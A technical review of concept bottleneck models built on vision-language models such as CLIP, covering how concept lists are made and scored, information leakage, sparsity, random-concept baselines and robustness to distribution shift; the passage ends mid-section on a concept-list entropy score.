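# Concept-based reasoning in vision-language models: interpretability and robustness to distribution shift

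## Concepts, bottlenecks and distribution shift

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two stages. It first scores an image against a list of concepts, which are properties that a person can name and check in the picture, such as "striped" or "red beak". It then computes a label using only those scores. An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to label through millions of unnamed numbers. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than a hundred works on CBMs, gives the example of a room. High scores for "indoor" and "brightness" lead to the label "living room", while a mistaken high score for "bed" would lead to "bedroom".

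Supporters of the bottleneck say it lets a person read the concept scores and correct any that are wrong. They also say its answers should stay accurate when test images differ from training images, because a bird keeps its red beak against any background. Both claims go back to work from 2020, when human annotators still supplied the concept labels. Vision-language models now often supply them, and the field has grown quickly. Knab and colleagues found two papers from 2020 for their survey and fifty from 2025.

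### Two kinds of vision-language model

Vision-language models (VLMs) learn from images and text together. Some measure how well an image and a text match. The best-known of these is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector in a shared space. The match score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each training step, they took a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false pairings.

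Such a model can classify images without further training. The user encodes the names of the candidate classes and picks the name whose encoding is closest to the image's. With this "zero-shot" method, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a benchmark of a thousand object categories. CLIP used none of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images on which ResNet-50 was trained. If the user replaces the class names with phrases like "webbed feet", the similarity between each phrase and the image becomes a concept score.

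Generative VLMs, such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, join an image encoder to a language model, so a user can show them a photograph of a bird, ask whether it has webbed feet and get an answer in words. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a concept bottleneck from a VLM's similarity scores or from its yes-or-no answers. A cosine similarity of 0.27, for example, means little without the values for other images to compare it with. A "yes" is easy to understand but doesn't show how uncertain the model is. Either can be wrong, and Debole and colleagues warn that a bottleneck can inherit the hallucinations and shortcuts of the VLM that supplies its concepts.

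### From image to concepts to label

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the present form of an idea that others had applied to faces and animals in 2009. A concept encoder g maps an image x to k concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f maps those scores to a label, ŷ = f(ĉ). The image can affect the label only through the k scores. The label predictor is usually simple, often a sparse linear layer in which each class's score is a weighted sum of a few concept scores. The weights then show how much each concept contributed.

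Training requires images with a true label y and true concepts c, and it can proceed in three ways. The independent regime trains g on images and true concepts and, separately, trains f on true concepts and labels. The two halves meet only at test time, when f receives g's imperfect scores for the first time. The sequential regime trains g first and then trains f on the scores that g produces, so f can adapt to g's usual errors. The joint regime trains both at once by minimising a single sum:

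L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here L_Y penalises wrong labels, L_C penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets the weight of L_C. Training with λ near zero produces an ordinary classifier, while training with a very large λ approximates the sequential regime.

Intervention means overwriting a concept score by hand at test time and letting f recompute the label. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who sees that an apparent bone spur on a knee X-ray is an artefact, corrects that score, and gets a new severity grade without retraining the model. The edit changes a number inside the model, so it can help even when the concept doesn't cause the disease. For example, correcting a swelling score can improve the grade even if swelling only accompanies arthritis.

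In simulations on knee X-rays, replacing just two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. When all ten concepts were corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, because its label predictor had been trained on true values. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse after correction because its scores no longer closely matched the concepts they were supposed to represent.

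### What counts as interpretable

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. Researchers have not agreed on a number that measures this. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, lists the three measures that bottleneck research uses instead: task accuracy (how often the predicted label is right), concept accuracy (how often the predicted concepts are right), and whether label predictions improve as someone corrects more concepts.

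A researcher can compute all three without having anyone use the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim call such testing "functionally-grounded" and consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model. Most work on bottlenecks skips those experiments. The expert who corrects the concepts is usually simulated by a program that copies true values from the dataset, so it doesn't make the mistakes a person might, such as misjudging a beak or overlooking an error.

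The three measures can also disagree. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two bottlenecks on synthetic pictures of simple solids. Both predicted the concepts and the labels perfectly. When every predicted concept score was replaced by its true value, the first model was still as accurate as a label predictor trained on true concepts, but the second was 67 percentage points less accurate. The second model's label predictor depended on small differences in the scores that are lost when the scores are rounded to yes or no. Intervention exposed the fault in this case, but Parisini and colleagues consider it a one-sided test, since a fall in accuracy after correction proves there is a fault while a rise does not rule one out.

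Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found in *CBM-Bench* that high concept and task accuracy can coincide with weak spatial grounding, meaning that a concept score draws on the wrong part of the image. A score for "red beak" may therefore not be based on the beak, and readers can't tell this from either accuracy figure.

### Leakage

Leakage is information in a concept score beyond what the named concept carries. Its definition uses mutual information, I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B and is zero when the two are independent. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the label. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the score for one concept carries more information about another concept than the true value does, I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ). Task leakage occurs when the score carries more information about the label than the true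 value does, I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y). Stripes are evidence for "zebra", so a stripe score can help predict that label without leaking.

Soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, make leakage easy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts a demonstration in which a model must classify handwritten digits as odd or even, with concepts for only two of the digits. For any other digit, the correct value of both concepts is "no", so these values cannot distinguish a 7 from an 8. The soft scores for a 7 and an 8 can still differ slightly, and the label predictor can learn to use this difference.

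A model is most likely to encode extra information in its concept scores when the concept set is incomplete, meaning that it lacks some of the information needed to predict the label. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts record. During training, the model may encode signs of spread in the score for, say, tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the tumour grade also alters this hidden information, and the recommendation changes for no medical reason.

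Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete. In a supporting experiment on bird classification with only 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck reached 47.6% task accuracy. A leaky bottleneck, which added 500 unnamed units, reached 73.3% with nearly the same concept accuracy. It still responded well to concept corrections, but this required a training penalty on label errors that remain after all the concepts have been corrected.

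By the three usual measures, then, the leaky model is no less interpretable. The argument is weaker for the doctor in the biopsy example, who cannot inspect what the unnamed units contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but replies that a strict bottleneck with the same 22 concepts explains no more and predicts worse. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) also allows that task leakage can be useful if controlled, but treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable. Leakage may also make corrections less reliable when the image distribution shifts.

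### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Test images are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training images and out-of-distribution otherwise. The shifts that matter for bottlenecks affect different parts of the model.

Sensor noise, blur and compression corrupt an image's pixels but don't change the scene. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) calls this a low-level shift. An ideal concept encoder would produce the same distribution of scores before and after the shift, but real encoders can fail to do this. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) shows a CLIP-based bottleneck labeling a cockatoo an American egret in a photograph with speckled noise, even though the bird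 is still clearly visible.

Changing an image's background can change which concepts are present but not the correct label, which Choi and colleagues call a concept-level shift. Such a shift is especially harmful when the training data contain a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that does not hold in general. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) uses an example from the MetaShift dataset, where most training pictures of beds also contain a cat, while the test pictures contain a dog. If "cat" is on the concept list, the label predictor may use it as evidence for "bed" and so get the label wrong even when every concept score is right. Average accuracy can hide such failures, so many studies also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

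Several things change at once at a new site, such as another hospital. The scanner, tissue staining and mix of patients may all differ, and often nobody can list every change.

The number of objects can also grow while the rule stays the same. Suppose a model learns to add the two handwritten digits in a picture and is then tested on pictures with five. A system that recognises each digit and applies addition needs no new training, whereas a classifier that has learned each pair as a single pattern cannot process the five digits.

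Bottlenecks rest on the hope that the link from concepts to label is more stable than the link from pixels to label. Choi and colleagues identify three ways this can fail: the concept scores change when they should not, the label predictor relies on concepts whose link to the label has changed, or the concept list lacks a concept that the new images require. In their tests, concept-based predictions were not inherently more robust than predictions directly from a model's features.

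### The first tests: knees, birds and moving backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested their design on two datasets with human concept annotations. The first contains 36,369 knee X-ray examples from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, each with a severity grade from 0 to 3 and ten clinical readings by radiologists, such as joint space narrowing. The second, CUB-200-2011 (CUB), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They used 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the bird annotations were noisy, they replaced them with the majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they gave all crows that label.

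They then built a third test, TravelingBirds, to see what happens when a spurious correlation breaks. They cut each CUB bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, with a different category of place for each species. At test time they shuffled the places, so a black-billed cuckoo that had always appeared on a forest path now appeared in a coffee shop. The table gives the measured errors; the knee column is the root mean square error in grades.

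| Model | Knee grade error | CUB species error | TravelingBirds species error | TravelingBirds concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% | 7.2% |

On knee X-rays, adding the concept layer did not reduce performance, and the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On ordinary bird photographs, the concept layer lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The bottlenecks predicted about 97% of the bird attributes correctly, compared with about 91% for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that Koh and colleagues trained afterwards on the standard network's internal features.

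The 97% is less impressive than it looks. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the attribute labels shared by each species with what annotators had marked in each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, partly because a leg or a tail is often out of sight. A model can score far above that level only by using cues to the species. A model that identifies the species could in principle look up its attributes and reach 100% concept accuracy without examining any of them in the photograph.

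Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the attributes marked in each photograph, and these identified at most 37.5% of species correctly, against 76% to 80% for the 2020 bottlenecks. The gap is wide, though 37.5% is a rough reference and not a strict ceiling, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph. The CUB results are good evidence that a network with a concept layer can name birds, but weak evidence that it uses the named attributes to do so.

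TravelingBirds is somewhat better evidence. A bottleneck that recognised the species from the background and then inferred the attributes from the species would have failed about as badly as the standard network. The bottlenecks had error rates 13 to 14.5 percentage points lower, so training on concepts probably changed which features they used. Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to species sharing concepts. Each species had one kind of background in training, but black wings occur in many species, so they appeared against many backgrounds. Sharing weakens the link between attribute and background but does not remove it, and the bottlenecks still misidentified nearly half of the birds.

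Koh and colleagues called TravelingBirds a toy experiment. The shift was extreme because no species kept its background, and shared attributes should help a model resist this kind of shift. They did not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust, and wrote that the result depends on the concepts and the shift. They also called the need for concept annotations during training a drawback of the design. Their annotations came from radiologists and crowd workers. CLIP, which appeared the following year, made it possible to score concepts without either group.

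## Building a concept layer on CLIP without concept labels

Since CLIP can score any phrase against an image, a list of phrases is enough to build a concept layer. Most designs that do this fit one formula:

f(x) = W C φ(x) + b

Here f is the whole classifier, and φ is the backbone, a pretrained network that turns an image x into a vector of d numbers. C is a matrix with one row per concept, and multiplying it by φ(x) gives one score per concept. In the simplest designs, each row of C is CLIP's encoding of a phrase. If all vectors have length 1, each score is then the cosine similarity between the image vector and the phrase vector. W is the label predictor, with one row of weights per class and one column per concept. The vector b adds a constant to each class's score.

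Suppose a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds using three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1. With only two classes, one row of weights is enough:

waterbird score = 1.2 × webbed feet − 1.0 × conical beak + 1.5 × water behind − 1.2

A positive total means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird". A duck on a lake has concept scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, so its total is 0.96 − 0.10 + 1.35 − 1.20 = 1.01, and the model correctly predicts "waterbird". If the same duck stands on grass, the score for water falls to 0.1. The total becomes 0.96 − 0.10 + 0.15 − 1.20 = −0.19, and the model wrongly predicts "landbird".

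The explanation shows that only the contribution of "water behind" changed, so its drop of 1.20 accounts for the whole change in the total. The concept scores are right in both pictures, so the error comes from the large weight on the background. The diagnosis would be less clear if information about the water had leaked into the score for webbed feet.

### Making the list of concepts

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced an early design of this kind in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They took their phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". ConceptNet covers common objects well but has little on bird species. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues took phrases from the language model GPT-3 instead. Their model correctly identified 74.31% of the birds in CUB with GPT-3's phrases and only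 2.19% with ConceptNet's.

For each class, they used three prompts to ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The second prompt can produce background concepts, such as water for a duck, which can lead to errors like the one above. For CUB, they used only the first prompt.

Five filters then shorten the list. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles, GPT-3 produced 177 concepts, and the filters left 142.

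| What the filter removes | Examples from CIFAR-10 | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Phrases too similar to a class name (similarity above 0.85) | "a car", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Phrases too similar to another concept (above 0.9) | "a street", because "a road" is on the list | 154 |
| Phrases with low CLIP scores on all training images | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
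| Concepts that the trained layer reproduces poorly | "a wheel", "a house" | 142 |

The fourth filter is meant to remove concepts that don't appear in the images, but it measures how strongly CLIP responds to a phrase, so it can also remove concepts that do appear. For example, it removed "legs" from a dataset full of horses, dogs and deer. The filters have almost no effect on accuracy, which was 86.26% with all of them and 86.56% with none, but they make the explanations more informative. Without them, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" went to "cars", "car" and "a car". The filters still miss some concepts that can't be seen, such as "loud music", which *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) found among the concepts of a label-free CBM.

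LaBo, which Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues described in *Language in a Bottle* (2022), starts from much more text. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a second language model cuts them into short phrases, and a selection step keeps 50 phrases per class. The selection maximises a weighted sum of two terms. The first favours phrases that CLIP matches to images of only a few classes. The second favours variety, and is high when every candidate phrase is similar to at least one chosen phrase. The sum is submodular, meaning that a phrase adds no more to it when chosen later than it would have added earlier. Repeatedly choosing the phrase that raises the sum most therefore gives a set whose score is within a constant factor of the best possible.

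Later work has kept the same basic method. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applied it to chest X-rays, using GPT-4o to propose the concepts and a version of CLIP trained on medical images to filter and score them.

### Scoring the concepts

LaBo and the CLIP version of the post-hoc CBM use CLIP's similarities directly as concept scores. C is fixed, so only the label predictor needs training. However, CLIP has to process every new image, which Debole and colleagues note adds computation at inference.

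Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built concept rows from labelled pictures. For each concept, they took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and used the direction in feature space that best separates the two groups. The pictures can come from a different dataset than the classifier's. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 60.0% with CLIP phrases and 52.0% with labelled pictures, but the comparison is uneven because there were 527 phrases and only 170 labelled concepts. For skin lesions, they used labelled pictures because CLIP is less reliable on specialist concepts such as "blue-whitish veil".

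They also proposed a hybrid model that adds a second linear layer from φ(x) to the label. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.0% to 69.1%, close to the 70.1% of a linear probe. But the second layer bypasses the concepts, so they no longer fully explain the prediction.

LaBo has no such bypass, but before training it gives each phrase a higher weight for the class GPT-3 wrote it to describe. This helps most when training images are scarce. With one image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a linear probe. With all the training data, the linear probe did better, at 87.4% to LaBo's 85.7%.

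CLIP's scores often don't match what people see. Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten images that CLIP scored highest for a phrase and asked which of them the phrase described. On average, the workers chose 14.1% of the images for phrases the researchers had selected, compared with 22.5% for phrases picked at random from the candidates. Yang and colleagues suggest that their selection favours specific phrases, which CLIP recognises less reliably. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, that a single vector for the whole image is too coarse to compare with a phrase about one small part. Its model gives each concept its own learned attention weights over image patches, so the score for "webbed feet" can draw mainly on the patches that show the feet.

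The label-free CBM uses CLIP to train its concept layer, C. Oikarinen and colleagues first compute CLIP's score for every concept on every training image. They then train C on top of a backbone, such as a ResNet-50, so that each concept's scores rise and fall across the training images as CLIP's do. To compare the two sets of scores, they rescale both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every value and take the cosine similarity. Cubing turns 3 into 27 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the images that show a concept most strongly dominate the comparison. After training, the model needs CLIP only if CLIP's image encoder is the backbone, as it was for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

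VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's similarities with yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around matching parts of an image, each with a confidence value. Srivastava and colleagues run the detector on each training image with the concepts that a language model listed for that image's class. If a box passes a confidence threshold, the image gets the label "yes" for that concept. They drop concepts that never get a box, which removes many non-visual phrases. The concept layer then learns to predict these labels. Some of its training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with the concept in that box, which should discourage the layer from relying on the background. The detector does not run at test time.

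The boxes tie a concept to a place in the image, but the labels still depend on the class. If the language model listed "red beak" for cardinals but not for another red-beaked bird, the detector never searches that bird's photographs for one, so the label is "no". The layer can therefore lower its training error by recognising the species, much as it could with the species-wide attribute labels that Koh and colleagues used for CUB.

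*Discover-then-Name* (2024) reverses the order, finding concepts first and naming them afterward. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each CLIP image vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions serve as the concepts, and CLIP's text encoder is used to name them. One set of named concepts can serve many datasets. But, as Debole and colleagues note, users cannot choose the concepts in advance, so a doctor could not ask for a particular clinical sign. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) also start with a sparse autoencoder, but they give a multimodal language model the images that activate each direction most. The model proposes names and scores them, and the method drops low-scoring concepts, including those that describe only the background.

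| Design | Source of concept names | What supervises the concept scores | Does a VLM run at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM (CLIP version) | ConceptNet | Nothing further; CLIP similarities are the scores | Yes, CLIP |
| LaBo | GPT-3 sentences | Nothing further; CLIP similarities are the scores | Yes, CLIP |
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3 lists | CLIP similarities on the training images | No, unless CLIP is the backbone |
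| VLG-CBM | Language-model lists | Grounding DINO boxes | No, unless CLIP is the backbone |
| Discover-then-Name | Names given after training | Reconstruction of CLIP's image vectors | Yes, CLIP |

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains on concept labels generated by CLIP, though it describes them as noisy and often incomplete.

### Keeping the weights sparse

High accuracy does not show that the concepts in such a model mean what their names suggest. W and C are both matrices, so their product is also just a matrix that maps image features to classes. Srivastava and colleagues worked out what happens if the entries of C are random numbers. Let w be the weights of any linear classifier on φ(x), k the number of concepts, and λ_max the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. A label predictor on top of the k random "concepts" can then imitate that classifier with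 an expected squared error of at most

λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d.

Once there are as many concepts as features, the concept layer need not restrict which linear classifiers the model can represent. The label-free CBM for ImageNet computes 4,505 concepts from 2,048 ResNet-50 features. With no limit on W, it could match a linear probe even if every concept name were wrong.

The usual remedy is to make W sparse by adding a training penalty that pushes most of its weights to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty to leave 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, so only 34,550 of the 4.5 million weights in their ImageNet model are nonzero. Removing the penalty raised accuracy from about 72% to 74%, but in the example they show, the ten most important concepts then accounted for almost none of the decision. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at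 an equal number of concepts per class.

In the label-free CBM, a concept's contribution to a single answer is its score, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplied by its weight. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also counted in favour. The model labelled another image "poke bonnet", a kind of hat. When Oikarinen and colleagues set the mistaken score for "a hat" to zero, the answer changed to the correct one, "strainer".

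They also edited the weights themselves, which affects every image. Five edits to the ImageNet model, changing ten weights in total, corrected 38 validation predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The gain is tiny, but the edits required no retraining, and a person chose each one by reading an explanation.

### Zero-shot prediction through concepts

These designs normally need training images to recognise a new class. They also don't explain CLIP's own zero-shot answers, because a trained linear layer replaces CLIP's comparison of the image with each class name, as *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) points out. Two designs from 2026 keep that comparison but make it using concepts.

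The first is EZPC, from Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. It applies the same matrix C to the image and to the class name. If t is CLIP's vector for a class name, the class score is the dot product of Cφ(x) and Ct, a sum with one term per concept. The class name's concept scores replace a trained row of W, so adding a class requires only its name. C starts as the CLIP encodings of phrases from the label-free CBM's lists. Training balances a penalty for moving C away from those encodings against a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from CLIP's predictions.

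Ozdemir and colleagues trained EZPC on 80% of the classes in each dataset and tested it with all class names as candidates. The table gives the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the training and held-out classes.

| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset) | 69.3% | 68.2% |
| CUB | 47.4% | 46.5% |
| ImageNet | 53.0% | 48.1% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2% | 35.2% |

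EZPC takes 5.90 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.77 for CLIP alone. SpLiCE, an earlier method that solves a separate optimisation problem for each image, takes 339 milliseconds and reaches only 7.0% on CUB.

Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction because the concept terms add up exactly to the class score. However, an exact sum doesn't ensure that the concepts match their names. At λ = 1, the leading concept for a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, was "a vibrant blue color". At λ = 100, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was a point higher and almost equal to CLIP's, but the leading concept for the same bird was "a whiptail lizard", and "a radiator cap" was also in the top ten. EZPC uses thousands of concepts, more than the number of dimensions in CLIP's vectors, so it can copy CLIP closely even when its concepts don't match their names. Some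 mismatches remain at the settings used for the main results. For example, the concepts for the cardinal include "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs).

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents the second design, MM-CBM, which adds separate concept layers for images and text on top of a frozen CLIP. The image layer learns from the boxes produced by OWLv2, another detector that takes phrases as input. The text layer learns how closely each concept relates to a class name or caption, as measured by a language model. MM-CBM sets negative concept scores to zero, multiplies the two lists of scores concept by concept, and adds up the products.

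When Shi and colleagues trained it on each of seven datasets and counted only the five largest products, its accuracy averaged 3.94 percentage points below a linear probe's. For the zero-shot test, they trained it once on captioned web images with a general list of 15,000 concepts and counted all the products. Its accuracy averaged 9.84 points below CLIP's. The gap was small for everyday objects (95.3% against 96.2% on CIFAR-10), larger on ImageNet (66.1% against 75.3%) and very large for birds (36.3% against 62.3% on CUB).

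Shi and colleagues suggest that the general list lacks the attributes that distinguish bird species. EZPC lost less than a point on CUB, but in that experiment its list included phrases written for birds, and it had trained on most of the species. But even when Ozdemir and colleagues trained EZPC only on ImageNet-100, its zero-shot accuracy on CUB was one point below CLIP's. The training objective probably explains part of the difference. EZPC learns to reproduce CLIP's predictions, while MM-CBM's image layer is trained to match what a detector found in the picture, so it can carry over less of the information in CLIP that the concepts don't cover.

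## What the concept layer costs in accuracy

Srivastava and colleagues proved an error bound for random concepts, so a small loss of accuracy does not show that a linear bottleneck relies on its named concepts. A few lines of algebra show how the label predictor can predict labels without relying on them.

### Why random concepts can work

In the notation introduced earlier, a linear bottleneck computes WCφ(x) + b, with k concepts and d image features. A linear probe computes Aφ(x) + b, where A has one row of weights per class. The two models agree on every image if WC = A.

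Suppose C has rank d, meaning that its rows span the whole feature space. This requires at least as many concepts as features. The matrix CᵀC then has an inverse, and the pseudoinverse C⁺ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ has the property that C⁺C is the identity matrix. Choosing W = AC⁺ gives

WCφ(x) = AC⁺Cφ(x) = Aφ(x)

The derivation uses the rank of C but not the meaning of its rows. If the features have 768 dimensions, as in one widely used version of CLIP, then 768 random vectors have rank 768 with probability 1, so a label predictor on top of them can reproduce any linear probe exactly.

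With only k random directions, where k is less than d, the copy is approximate. The directions span a k-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a fraction k/d of any weight vector's squared length. The missing fraction, 1 − k/d, appears as a factor in the error bound. In practice, fewer than d directions may be enough. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the features all lie in a smaller, m-dimensional subspace, m random directions suffice.

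Sparsity limits this trick because AC⁺ is usually dense, with every class using every concept. If each class may use only five concepts, the label predictor must approximate each row of A with a combination of five rows of C. Five random directions in a 768-dimensional space capture on average 0.65% of that row's squared length. Training can improve on this by picking the best five concepts on the list, but directions that match real differences between classes still have a large advantage over random ones.

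Non-linear scores can also limit accuracy. Rounding each score to yes or no destroys information, and W and C no longer multiply into a single matrix. A reversible function such as tanh limits accuracy less. It squeezes each score into the range from −1 to 1 but loses no information, so a flexible label predictor can undo it, as Schmalwasser and colleagues point out. A linear label predictor can't undo it exactly.

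Experiments support this argument. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained linear bottlenecks on ImageNet-100 using either nonsense "concepts" such as "psybxtfoqxlw" or words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. Both gave more than 85% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that bottlenecks using standard concept lists were only marginally more accurate than those using the same number of random directions.

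*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for the same problem by shuffling the concept labels across the training images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then fall to chance accuracy, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The label-free CBM stayed well above chance. Replacing all its concept scores with the true values also sharply reduced its accuracy.

Schmalwasser and colleagues devised a more revealing test on Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each picture shows one object, such as a red striped square. An object's true concepts determine which of 36 classes it belongs to. After training each bottleneck, they replaced its learned label predictor with the correct rule for assigning classes from concepts.

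| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy with learned predictor | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP similarities (label-free CBM) | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO boxes (VLG-CBM) | 100% | 4% |

Chance accuracy is about 3%. VLG-CBM's predictor classified every object correctly, even though its scores were almost useless when read as the concepts they were named after. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs and often fails to detect abstract shapes on a white background, so the 4% doesn't apply to birds. The result in the first row applies more widely. Random labelling errors mostly cancel out during training, but the concept layer learns a mistake that the labeller repeats on similar images.

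### Counting effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues compare bottlenecks at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class in W. To reach a target NEC, they train W under a range of sparsity penalties, pick the version closest to the target and delete its smallest weights. They report accuracy at an NEC of 5, which is few enough concepts for a person to inspect easily, and average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The table shows both for models built on CLIP features.

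| Concept layer | CIFAR-10, at 5 | CIFAR-10, average | ImageNet, at 5 | ImageNet, average | CUB, at 5 | CUB, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.55% | 77.45% | 18.04% | 39.63% | 25.37% | 40.13% |
| LaBo | 78.69% | 82.05% | 24.27% | 45.53% | 41.97% | 59.27% |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05% | 85.43% | 52.88% | 62.24% | 31.35% | 52.70% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 88.63% | 59.74% | 62.70% | 60.38% | 66.03% |

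Limiting the number of concepts widens the accuracy gap between methods. On ImageNet, VLG-CBM and the label-free CBM have nearly the same average accuracy but are almost seven points apart at five concepts. Random directions lose much more accuracy than either, though they still classify two-thirds of CIFAR-10 images correctly with five concepts per class.

The accuracy of random directions also depends on the features they are applied to. When Srivastava and colleagues used a ResNet-18 already trained to classify the CUB species, five random directions per class reached 68.91%, well above the label-free CBM's 53.51%. VLG-CBM reached 75.79%, less than a point below the standard network's 76.70% but only about seven points above the random directions.

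Limiting the number of concepts also makes short explanations more faithful. Many bottlenecks display the five largest contributions to an answer even though dozens of others affect it. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, which changed 49.21% of the label-free CBM's predictions and 81.40% of LaBo's. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, as expected, since that model was already trained to use about five.

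In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extended the measure to the number of contributing concepts, which counts the concepts that contribute to an individual decision instead of the weights for a whole class. They also found that VLG-CBM still leaks information because its concept labels depend on the image's class. A small count limits how many concept scores the label predictor can use, but not what information each score carries.

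Some of the accuracy loss comes from sparsity. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compared several bottlenecks at about 30 effective concepts, and the standard model without a concept layer was the most accurate on every dataset. But when the standard model was restricted to sparse weights, it did poorly and was less accurate than the label-free CBM. Concept scores can therefore work better than raw features when a classifier can use only a few inputs, even though they work worse without that limit.

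### CBM-Suite: making the concept list matter

Tapli and colleagues took a different approach with CBM-Suite, a set of changes to the label-free design. Its first part scores a concept list before anyone trains a bottleneck. A vision-language model measures the similarity between an image and every concept, and the method rescales these similarities and keeps the 100 highest. A softmax turns them into positive numbers p₁, …, p₁₀₀ that add up to 1, and the score is their entropy:

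H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

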